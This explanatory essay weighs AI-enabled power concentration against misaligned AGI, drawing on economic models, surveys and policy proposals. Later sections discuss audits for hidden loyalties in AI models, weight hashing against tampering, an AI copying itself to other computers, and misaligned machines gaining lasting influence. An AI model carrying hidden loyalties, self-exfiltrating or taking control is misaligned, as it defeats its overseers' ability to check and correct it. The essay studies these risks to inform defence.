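Even people who agree about almost everything else disagree about whether rule by a few would be acceptable if everyone else lived comfortably. As Mowshowitz reads him, Patel thinks it would be wrong for the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page to own galaxies, even if everyone else had $10 million a year. Mowshowitz finds this "perfectly okay", as long as the political system is stable and people can enjoy their money in peace. He would happily let others own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and neither he nor his loved ones aged or died. He also cites a research review in *Nature* that found that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health.

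One of his readers replied that the review had measured the wrong thing, because very unequal societies might make nobody sad and still be too unstable to protect anyone's property. Mowshowitz largely concedes this by making stability a condition. A society where most people had no political say might therefore fail his test too, unless something else stopped the owners from taking everyone's money back.

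Scott Alexander is more relaxed in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), an essay for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass". He expects AI to bring either annihilation or plenty for everyone, with only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" in which a few oligarchs take everything. He says people would be fine even under the oligarchs, because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and the worst case would then be owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

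The essay is partly a joke, but its arithmetic is correct. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so a tenth of a galaxy that size would give each of the eight billion people alive more than one star.

The obvious objection is that this relies on the generosity of the rich. Readers asked what would happen if Amodei broke his promise or if other people ended up with the wealth. Others pointed out that more than 200 billionaires have promised to give away at least half of their fortunes, and that only one of them would have to keep that promise. Even a selfish owner might give everybody a moon for the status.

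One generous owner could make everyone rich, but they might still not be safe. People who owned a moon but had no army would need every other owner to leave them alone, or a protector strong enough to stop those who wouldn't. Whoever provided their income could also attach conditions to it. One reader imagined a future government halving the payments to people whose politics it disliked.

Some critics are more concerned about the rest of the universe than about the comfort of the people with moons. One critic, replying to Mowshowitz, imagines that twenty people own 99% of all resources and use them in ways that do little for others. The remaining 1% could support only a hundredth as many people, or the same number for a hundredth as long. Someone who might have lived for 10 trillion years would die after 100 billion. The critic argues that the loss would feel just as unfair when the time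 came, even though both numbers sound like forever, and compares the owners to rich people whose soldiers take all the timber and leave the poor to freeze in winter.

### Could the first owners keep everything?

Fortunes held a thousand years ago have had little predictable effect on today's world. Christiano (2014) argued in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* that human-level AI might change this, so that the distribution of resources soon after its arrival could last for a very long time.

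He starts with a deliberately unrealistic model in which whoever controls resources also controls everything those resources produce. As in Trammell and Patel's forecast, the most patient investors eventually hold nearly everything. Their shares then stop changing, so someone who owns 1% of the world keeps that 1%.

This doesn't happen today, mainly because people are the world's most important resource and nobody can control what the next generation will want. Christiano gives four more specific reasons, and he expects AI to weaken all of them.

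| Why large holdings shrink today | How AI could change this |
|---|---|
| Each generation has different values from the last | Owners could choose the values of their AI systems |
| Most income goes to workers | Owners would also receive the income from work that AI does |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | AI systems that shared the owners' values might gain political rights and oppose this |
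| Owners die, and the managers who take over want different things | An AI manager could share the owner's aims exactly, and copies of it could carry on indefinitely |

Wages alone can quickly shrink a rich family's share of the world's wealth. If capital receives 30% of income, a family living only off its 1% of the world's capital gets 0.3% of the world's income. If everyone saves at the same rate and each generation's wealth consists entirely of what the previous one produced, the family's share of wealth falls from 1% to 0.3% in one generation and 0.09% in two. If nobody earns wages, it stays at 1%.

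Owners can also lose money through bad luck, or because somebody else spots a better opportunity. Christiano replies that a clever owner with 1% of everything would also hold a 1% stake in whoever was likely to benefit. The owner would have to be able to buy into every promising new venture, which landowners largely failed to do during the Industrial Revolution.

Christiano's reasoning applies to political rulers too. Dictatorships often soften when the dictator dies, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin. AI that kept enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death would prevent this, and so would medicine that kept him alive. His regime could then last as long as rule by misaligned AI.

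*On owning galaxies* doubts that present wealth would last. It argues that AI truly aligned with humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve the existing distribution of property. Alexander replied that companies instead train models to follow company rules, which will probably include obeying the law. If that worked, governments would ask their AI how to get through the transition safely, and nobody would have much time to reorganise the economy. Money might keep its value simply because the existing system had survived.

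Christiano called his conclusion plausible but "very far from certain". He worried most that a large share of influence might pass to machines with alien values during the transition and then stay with them. This could happen without any sudden catastrophe.

### Could a dictator learn to be good?

A permanent ruler would do less damage if he came to want what was actually good. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), say that a surprising number of their draft readers expected this. If careful thought leads almost everyone to the same moral truth, a dictator with superhuman advisers might discover and act on it. Even a global dictatorship could then have a good chance of producing a mostly great future.

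Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would agree so readily. Supporters of different moral theories can agree about health and wealth today because both are useful for almost any purpose. Advanced technology would let people pursue their ultimate aims, which differ much more. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might want to create minds in a state of constant bliss. Someone who thinks that satisfying preferences matters might object that such minds would have few preferences left. A dictator might also have no interest in moral reflection.

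If rulers don't come to agree, their number matters, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with good values. That person could bargain with the others for resources they didn't much want. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists intense concentration of power as one of the things that could prevent such bargains.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how much the number of rulers matters. In its simplest model, most rulers care only about nearby galaxies, but *B* of them want to fill distant galaxies with flourishing beings, and *R* others want to use those same galaxies for something incompatible. If all of them have equal resources, they achieve *B*/(*B* + *R*) of the possible value, or none if *B* is zero.

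Suppose that one person in 10,000 would belong to each of these small groups. With *N* rulers chosen at random, the expected share is

½ × [1 − (1 − 0.0002)^*N*]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one ruler cares about the distant galaxies, and the half is the chance that such a person has good values. A single ruler would achieve 0.01% of the possible value on average, a thousand rulers 9%, and 10,000 rulers 43%. Above about 100,000 rulers, the average stays close to 50%.

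After adding other considerations, including the danger that one ruler might destroy everything, Forethought puts the best number of rulers at between 10,000 and a million. Under this model, if automation shifted power from labour to a million owners of capital, almost nothing would be lost compared with rule by all eight billion people, whereas a coup by ten people would lose nearly everything.

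The numbers depend heavily on guesses about how common good values are. The model's rulers are also a random sample of humanity, but people who seize power together are likely to resemble each other and to be worse than average. For these reasons, and because extreme concentration of power is unfair in itself, Forethought suspects that the best number of rulers is higher than its models' estimates.

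### How much would be lost?

The model assumes that using twice as many galaxies well is twice as good. People who reject this may rank the outcomes very differently.

| What someone cares about most | Loss from extinction | Loss from tyranny | Loss if everyone is rich but a few rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | Total | Depends on how cruel the rulers are | Small, and many people would gain |
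| As much flourishing as possible | Nearly total, unless the AI creates something valuable | Nearly total, unless the rulers have good values | Large, unless some owners have good values |
| Good lives for a large but limited population | Total | Large | Small |
| Avoiding extreme suffering | Possibly small | Possibly the worst of all | Small, if the owners aren't cruel |
| Political equality | Total | Very large | Large |

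Someone who wants as much flourishing as possible need not require it to be human. If AI systems can have good lives, a civilisation of them might be very valuable. But Christiano warned against assuming that machines would share this tolerance or any other human value. An AI might fill the universe with activity that no conscious being enjoys.

People who value political equality for its own sake object to even the most comfortable kind of rule by a few. Philosophers in the republican tradition argue that a slave with a kind master still isn't free, because the master could turn cruel at any time. Similarly, people who owned moons but had no vote would depend on their rulers' goodwill, however rich they were and even if that goodwill never ran out. Few people who hold this view would prefer extinction, so they would see the comfortable outcome as a serious loss but not the worst one.

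A concern for equality could also favour rule by a kindly AI over rule by kindly billionaires. Ordinary people would not govern themselves under either, but under the AI no human would be subject to another's will, as nearly everyone would be under a few billionaires no wiser than the people they ruled. This argument applies only if the AI really is kind, and the people it ruled might be unable to find out until it was too late to stop it.

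## Is corporate power over AI the main problem even without AGI?

Many critics of the AI industry think that, whether or not anybody ever builds AGI, the central problem is the control a few companies already have over the most capable models and the data centres that run them. The debate over whether AGI's owners or misaligned AGI would be the greater danger assumes that AGI is the thing to worry about, and these critics don't accept that. Some add that talk of AGI and alignment helps the companies keep their power.

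The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI joined calls to slow AI development (Bond, Neely and Nadworny, *AI CEOs call for industry slowdown*, 2026). Lennard replied in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. In an interview with Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the companies' warnings "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the industry.

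Some critics who distrust the companies still think the danger is real. In its statement *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future accepts that the technology is dangerous and demands strict regulation because the companies can't regulate themselves. Common Dreams' *The Swarm of Corporate Executives Is the AI Threat* (2026) calls for better safety work as well as a confrontation with corporate power.

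### Harm from AI that works

Butterick argues that the ordinary business of selling and buying AI could be enough to end liberal democracy, even if nobody acts maliciously and nothing malfunctions. He compares the process to a river carving the Grand Canyon just by flowing downhill. He is not a neutral observer, since he is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases about AI.

Butterick argues that AI companies can charge more for software that lets employers cut staff than for software that makes staff a little better at their jobs. He cites an estimate that AI investment will reach $700 billion in 2026, and he thinks only replacing workers on a large scale could justify that much investment.

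Butterick expects AI companies to directly provide much of the food and medicine needed by people who lose their wages, as employers once did in company towns, because that would leave the companies rather than the government in control of the benefits. The First Amendment prevents the government from taking away Americans' unemployment benefit for insulting it, but a private company could cut off anyone who insulted it. People who relied on the company might also take its side whenever it clashed with the government, which would leave nobody to hold it to account.

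Other businesses would suffer too. A law firm that replaces its junior lawyers with AI saves money at first, but its rivals can do the same, and the AI company could eventually sell legal advice directly to the firm's clients. Power would then move to a handful of AI companies from most other owners of capital as well as from workers, so describing the shift as one from labour to capital is too simple. But competition could hurt the AI companies in the same way.

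The weakest step in Butterick's argument is the return of the company town. Butterick finds it inconceivable that AI companies would consent to high taxes, but governments don't normally need a taxpayer's consent. They would also have a strong motive to tax the companies. By Butterick's figures, income and payroll taxes supplied 84% of US federal revenue in 2023, and unemployment of 30% would shrink revenue from both while more people needed help.

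His argument also depends on powerful AI more than he suggests. Little of what he describes would happen if AI only helped accountants work faster. AI would have to be able to replace a large part of the workforce, which comes fairly close to the work-based definition of AGI.

### How talk of AGI could help the companies

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how AGI has come to dominate the debate.

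Müller and Spielkamp argue that people start by supposing AGI might arrive and end up treating its arrival as a fact that policy has to work around. People then ask how to align AGI, rather than whether anyone should build it, who should do so and under what limits. In this reasoning, even a tiny probability of extinction, multiplied by countless future lives, outweighs any wrong done to people today. Müller and Spielkamp think this calculation makes guesses look like measurements. It also leaves out rights, which many people believe nobody may violate for the sake of benefits elsewhere.

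Müller and Spielkamp argue that prioritising extinction risk suits AI companies, even though it looks neutral because nearly everyone opposes extinction. Companies keep their profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it kills everyone. A rule against discriminatory software, by contrast, costs a company money this year.

The complaint about guesswork is fair, and it applies to every estimate of how likely a takeover is. But extinction is a large problem even if we count only people alive now. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A critic has to argue that the probability is much lower than 1%, or that nobody should act on such guesses.

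Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that safety researchers neglect disasters with complicated causes. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity can't deal with threats to its survival. If each of those three steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 12.5% chance. It's reasonable to give long chains of events less weight, but that would still be too high to ignore.

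The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that the belief that AGI is close keeps investors and governments paying for ever larger models, which only a few companies have the data, chips and customers to build. It argues that extinction warnings have a similar effect, because they make AI seem all-powerful and encourage a race with China. The belief that AGI is close also changes who counts as an expert. Nurses know a lot about what would happen if AI took over part of patient care, but people who make predictions about AGI tend to treat them as people who will be affected by automation.

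The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025) treats the companies' power as the central issue whether or not the technology works well. A bad system for screening benefit claims can certainly hurt people who can't avoid it. Parts of its case have dated badly. AI Now cited scholars who think AI models can only rework what humans have already created, which is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI model that disproved the unit-distance conjecture. But the argument about power doesn't depend on the scholars' claim.

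Critics of corporate power hurt their own cause when they dismiss AGI as marketing, because they then have little reason to prepare for mass automation, which could give AI companies far more power than they have now. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with what AI might do.

A warning can also be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. Many people who fear extinction support measures that would hurt AI companies, such as the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose. The warnings help the companies most when paired with the claim that only the companies can keep everyone safe. O'Sullivan (2025) writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the industry's leaders do pair them.

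Daron Acemoglu accepts that current models act in ways that are misaligned with human objectives, but in posts collected by Gans (2026) in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he asks, "Which humans? Whose objectives?" He points to how much richer and more politically influential AI's leaders have become. His objection seems better than calling misalignment a distraction, because it allows for concern about both AI that disobeys people and the people who would control it if it obeyed.

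### Fast progress and slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect it to improve very quickly, but they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than its capabilities do. They set out this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which they published in November to announce a new research organisation called STABL. It builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

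Kapoor and colleagues contrast their position with two others. Technological determinists believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Many AI executives hold this view, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore focus on slowing AI down. People at the other extreme treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

In medicine, for example, a determinist might expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease within a few years. A sceptic would answer that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about trials and ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

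They therefore want many defences against AI's risks, with alignment as only one, and they think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand shocks and recover. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Even if three leading companies aligned their models perfectly, a criminal could still use another developer's model, so hospitals and banks would need to be able to survive an attack.

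If institutions set the pace of adoption, workers will keep their leverage for longer, and governments will have more time to reform taxes and labour law. That weakens the argument for working on alignment alone. But slow adoption would do less to prevent a coup, which would need AI in only a few places. The economist Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, worries that AI's productivity could concentrate power globally and undermine vital political institutions. He wants countries to strengthen the local foundations of those institutions, which would be one form of resilience.

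Kapoor and colleagues offer critics of corporate power only partial support. They think slowing change can buy valuable time, but they oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake, and they cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of doing so. But a taxi driver might resist out of a reasonable concern about who will own the cars.

This position is weakest if AI automates AI research. Kapoor and colleagues are testing for this possibility and plan to repeat the tests as models improve. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. If research turned out to have few bottlenecks, governments might have too little time to adjust.

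### Do extinction warnings distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on distraction. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about immediate harms such as bias, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

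| Effect of reading extinction headlines | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not used | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not used | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not used | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
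| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not used | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The significance labels account for the large number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

Extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, but didn't consistently make them less worried about anything else. Only one result fits the distraction claim, a fall of 0.42 points in May, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it, whichever headlines they had read.

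These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading a frightening article makes people stop worrying about other dangers. They are much weaker evidence about politics, because participants could rate every danger highly, while a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted, but says they don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

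The political record is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 came after a spring of extinction warnings but still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later focused much more on catastrophic risks.

Müller and Spielkamp's evidence of influence includes $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. Open Philanthropy also funded a fellow who worked for Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about long-term risks gained money and access, but not that they took either from people working on present harms, since the donors might otherwise have spent the money on fighting malaria.

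*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the safety side, argues that one concern about AI generally reinforces another. That seems plausible for rules that address both concerns, such as making companies liable for harm, but less plausible when a company offers voluntary safety research in place of such rules.

The available results on the public's greatest fears about AI mostly compare job losses with extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's participants put job losses among the most pressing risks, alongside bias and misinformation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, which have a practical interest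 in finding persuasive messages.

Neither result shows how concentrated power would rank. Someone may fear losing their job to AI without caring much who owns it, or dislike technology billionaires while having a secure job. Elections don't settle the question either. A headline listed on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page described the November 2026 midterms as a vote against "data centers, AI and oligarchy", but people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills. In any case, public concern is better evidence of which policies could win support than of which danger is greater.

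### Could people still take the power back?

Someone who is more worried about AGI can accept that AI companies have too much power, and that this is a serious problem, but still think it can wait because people can correct it over decades. Employees can resign, customers can leave, and courts can order a company to pay damages. Governments have also broken up monopolies before. After AGI, these checks might all stop working.

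Critics answer that power can become permanent without anyone losing the legal right to challenge it. Butterick draws on Langdon Winner's account of the tomato harvester. Only growers with plenty of capital could afford the machine, and California went from about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, with the loss of some 32,000 jobs. Winner argues more generally that people have the most choice before they adopt a technology, because afterwards their investments and habits are built around it.

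AI Now argued in a June 2025 report that by subsidising data centres and providing the power they need, governments gain a reason to protect the companies that use them. At the time, seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Breaking them up might also reduce millions of people's pension savings, which gives governments a reason not to try.

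Legal powers are also of little use if nobody exercises them. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, says American law already covers much of the damage AI could do, for example through the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that federal officials won't charge AI companies under it. He thinks passing more laws would be an empty gesture while this continues.

These points show that reversing corporate power is getting harder, but not that it is already impossible. Butterick ends his earlier essay by saying that AI companies still need the public more than the public needs them. People worried about AGI believe something close to this, so both camps have a reason to act before the companies stop needing workers. The companies that dominate AI now are also the most likely to control the first AGI, so a regulator who limited their power today would be working on the later problem too.

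If AGI never arrives, someone who feared only AGI would have little reason to worry about AI, but AI Now would still object to a few companies deciding how hospitals, schools and welfare offices use it.

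## Where would one more researcher or dollar do more good?

People who worry about AI companies now and people who worry about AGI later both have reason to act soon, but a graduate or donor still has to choose which problem to work on or fund. The size of each risk is a matter of judgement, but there are rough figures for how many people already work on each problem and how much money it receives.

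### How many people work on each problem?

80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who were trying to stop AI from concentrating power, and even fewer working on it full-time. In September 2025, the only public grant programme it knew of for this work was worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year including overheads, $4 million would pay for 20 researchers for a year.

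Funding has since grown. The grantmaker Longview Philanthropy kept its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* open until 2 July 2026. It expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million a year and to last 6 to 18 months, with larger renewals for successful projects. It also offered to support individuals while they retrained. Twenty grants of $500,000, for example, would total $10 million, two and a half times the size of the earlier programme.

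*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has the most detailed count of alignment researchers, with estimates of each organisation's staff based on websites, LinkedIn and published work. Its totals were about 600 full-time technical AI safety staff (up from about 300 in 2022) and another 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year, so it may now be above 700.

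The count is probably too low. It includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought the company had more than 40. Another reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept rising, which suggested that people often worked in the field for years before he found them. On that basis, the true figure for 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200, which is consistent with 80,000 Hours' figure of about 1,000.

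If 40 people work on AI-enabled power concentration, technical safety has 15 to 30 times as many. One new researcher adds 2.5% to the smaller field and less than 0.2% to the larger one. If Longview's grants doubled the smaller field, one new researcher would add 1.25% to it.

### Do economists and unions count?

These figures leave out nearly everyone who already tries to limit concentrated power. Unions may bargain over which jobs a hospital can automate, competition authorities may block mergers between AI companies, and democracy groups may defend election officials against a president who wants to overrule them. If 10,000 such people each spent 1% of their time on work that would also restrain the owners of AGI, that would equal 100 full-time staff, more than all the specialists combined.

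Longview asks applicants to address a specific way AI could lead to an extreme concentration of power, and to plan for AI much more capable than today's. It doesn't want proposals about existing inequalities. But it accepts defences that have nothing to do with AI, because courts and legislatures restrain anyone who tries to take over, whatever tools they use.

It makes more sense to count the people working on each remedy than to count everyone working on the problem. Thousands of people work on taxing the rich, so an extra campaigner adds very little. Hardly any of them could check whether a military AI model has a hidden loyalty to the executive who built it, and someone who could would be joining a tiny field.

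The 500 people in policy and advocacy include 15 at the AI Now Institute and 8 at Forethought. Adding all 500 to the alignment total would wrongly count some people who work on concentrated power as working on alignment.

### Which remedies could one more person advance?

| Measure | What it would mainly protect | What limits the effect of extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on capital | Incomes | Well-connected campaigners already push for them and lose |
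| Public ownership of AI shares | Incomes | Whoever runs the fund gains influence over the companies |
| Wide access to the best models | People's ability to compete and to check what they are told | Criminals may get access too |
| Transparency rules | The chance to notice a power grab early | Somebody has to be able to act on the information |
| AI for oversight bodies | Courts, legislatures and the press | Governments have to let them see the records |

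Scott Alexander argues against campaigning for capital taxes in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Thomas Piketty already fight hard for a wealth tax and keep losing, and he doubts that everyone who expects transformative AI could together improve the campaign's chances by even a percentage point.

This seems right about campaigning but less so about design. Existing proposals mostly suit an economy where people live on wages and capital moves slowly. If automation puts millions of people out of work, legislators may suddenly want a tax that can cope with very high returns and with owners who can move their money within days. Boaz Barak thinks such policies will be much better if people work them out in advance rather than in response to a backlash. A good draft could then matter a great deal, and only a few people need to write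 it.

Alexander would rather work on how AI companies are set up. OpenAI used to limit its investors to 100 times what they put in and promised any further profit to a nonprofit. If the company had ended up with most of the world's money, the public might in principle have received nearly all of it. He thought this arrangement was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, and objected when OpenAI announced plans to change it. OpenAI went ahead in October 2025, removing the cap and giving its nonprofit foundation about 26% of the shares instead. A handful of lawyers and state officials had a real chance to influence those terms, a better one than most supporters of a wealth tax have of influencing tax law.

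Governments could also buy AI shares for the public, now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market. If the leading AI companies made $2 trillion a year in profit and a public fund owned a tenth of them (both numbers are invented), the fund's share would be $200 billion a year, or nearly $600 for each American. That would help, but nobody could live on it, and people in countries without such a fund would get nothing. A president who controlled the fund could also use its shareholder votes to put allies on the companies' boards, so unless the fund was independent, it might concentrate political power even as it spread income.

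Companies already sell most of their best models to anyone who can pay, so keeping access wide partly means continuing to do this. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the most capable AI widely whenever this is safe. When it isn't, companies could still give access to several trusted groups, such as Congress and independent auditors, so that no one group pulls far ahead of the others.

Transparency rules look more promising for a few extra people to work on. 80,000 Hours favours stronger protection for whistleblowers and rules requiring companies to disclose what their models can do, how they use them internally and what instructions they train them to follow. Longview is interested in independent groups that would watch for secret agreements between governments and AI companies. Ten good analysts could make a real difference to that work. But disclosure alone does little if the president and the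 company both benefit from what it reveals.

That is one reason to give oversight bodies their own AI. Barak points out in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that officials can't hide wrongdoing from an AI by producing too many documents to read. An AI monitor could also have access to more secrets than a human inspector, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards. An inspector general might ask it whether an intelligence agency had searched for the names of opposition politicians and receive only the answer and the relevant records.

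The records have to exist first. Longview suggests treating the logs of government AI systems as official records that agencies must keep, with judges controlling who can read them. This is work for a few lawyers and engineers, and its dullness makes it more attractive because it could be done before anyone has a strong interest in stopping it.

### What have governments and companies proposed?

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for new policy in areas including public safety, taxes and the balance of power. He thought governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he no longer thinks transparency laws are enough. He wants developers to put their most advanced models through rigorous tests and audits, as makers of cars, aircraft and drugs must. He also wants the release of unsafe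 models "blocked or reversed".

Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. He said he would set up an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar" but gave few details, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

These proposals are mostly about safety. They would not change who owns AI companies, and a power to block models would give the government more control over those companies. Someone who wants to spread power in the United States may have the best chance for now in Congress, the courts and the companies themselves, where a president's opposition matters less.

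### Could the work make things worse?

80,000 Hours calls preventing concentrated power "a bit of a minefield". A detailed report on how to seize a country with AI might help its defenders, but it would also help anyone planning to do it. If powerful people become convinced their rivals are about to take control, each may decide to seize it first. Publicity could also turn people who expect to gain from AI against even modest safeguards.

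Some measures that make it harder for one person or group to seize power make it easier for another. Close government supervision of an AI company, for example, makes a coup harder for the chief executive but easier for the president. Longview warns that even technical work can have this effect, because the methods inspectors use to find secret loyalties in AI models could help a state control how companies train them.

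Some kinds of work are more likely to backfire than others. 80,000 Hours thinks transparency measures and alignment audits are harder to misuse than detailed studies of how a takeover might happen. It also recommends less hostile language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". Longview asks applicants how someone might misuse their results and whether their project could increase other extreme risks. It won't fund partisan work or attempts to influence elections.

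Even a small chance of serious harm can outweigh a likely benefit. If a campaign has an 80% chance of lowering the risk of extreme power concentration by one percentage point and a 20% chance of raising it by five, it raises the risk by 0.2 points on average. An alignment researcher whose experiment fails has usually only wasted some time. The chance of backfiring is therefore a reason to give less weight to power concentration being the more neglected problem, though this reason is weaker for work on audits or record-keeping.

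### Work that serves both aims

Someone who can't decide between alignment and power concentration may not need to, since audits for hidden aims help with both.

An audit is useful only if the model that people use is the one that auditors examined. To check this, Longview suggests that the developer compute a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, from the audited model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The developer would then lodge the hash with an independent registry. If a ministry later computes the hash of its copy and gets a different result, somebody has changed the model. A matching hash rules out tampering after the audit, but not a loyalty that the auditors missed. To rule that out, they would also need reliable logs of the training data and of who had access to it.

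Security inside AI companies has a similar double use. Strict limits on who can alter or copy a model would hinder a foreign spy, a disloyal executive and an AI trying to copy itself to another computer. But if the chief executive can override every control alone, the limits may protect the company well from thieves while doing nothing to stop the chief executive. Requiring independent approval for every change would help guard against both.

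Training AI to obey the law could stop it from helping with a coup, and an AI that respects the law even when its own aims conflict with it is also less likely to take over. But legality is hard to turn into instructions. Longview asks what a model should do when an order looks valid but a court would probably overturn it. A model that refuses is acting as a judge, but if it complies, the damage may be irreversible by the time a real judge hears the case. Some lawful orders could still concentrate power, and a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law.

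Barak doubts that AI refusals would provide much protection. A human official who receives a strange order can talk to a neighbour or read the news, but an AI in a classified facility may know almost nothing about what is happening outside. Armed forces will also want systems that follow clear rules, so he expects pressure for models that refuse less. He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks were good for Americans' civil liberties, but he wouldn't want an AI to decide for itself to leak secrets.

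Longview is more open than Barak to AI that reports wrongdoing, and would fund systems that let government models flag illegal requests. The two views may be compatible if the model reports to a judge or an inspector general rather than to the newspapers. Elected representatives could then decide what it reports and to whom, as Barak wants, and the model wouldn't have to judge whether the whole government had become illegitimate.

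### Control or distribution?

Other measures reduce one danger but increase the other. Barak describes this as a choice between control and distribution. Fear of misuse or accidents leads people to restrict access to the best models, keep research secret and discourage open models that anyone can download, while fear of concentrated power leads them to do the opposite. He thinks neither extreme would end well, but he is particularly wary of measures that reduce competition or reserve advanced AI for a few people. He would keep restrictions narrow and aim them at specific, measurable risks.

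Merging the leading AI projects shows the conflict most clearly. A single developer would have less reason to cut corners, and fewer people would be able to misuse the best models. But whoever ran that developer would control nearly all the most capable AI in the world. 80,000 Hours adds that the struggle to become the only developer might be reckless, because losing would be so much worse than it is now.

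The right balance may depend on the type of danger. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, since even a small hospital could afford an AI that installs updates and monitors its network all night. Restricting access would leave many such hospitals exposed. He is less sure about biological weapons, where a model's refusal to help can give defenders time. He would use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare for faster vaccine production, because open models will keep improving.

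He also thinks companies can detect misuse without withholding their models. A North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the only risk was a refusal, but would hesitate if the attempt could expose the whole operation. Monitoring works only while the model runs on the company's computers. Anyone who downloads an open model can use it unobserved, so monitoring is a much better argument for wide access to commercial models than for releasing the weights.

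Amodei's proposal to block unsafe models raises the same conflict. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to letting the makers of branded drugs design an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could pass. The comparison has some force, because safety tests that cost $20 million per model would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. But the same tests might stop a dangerous model, and a government could pay for them or exempt small models without giving up on safety.

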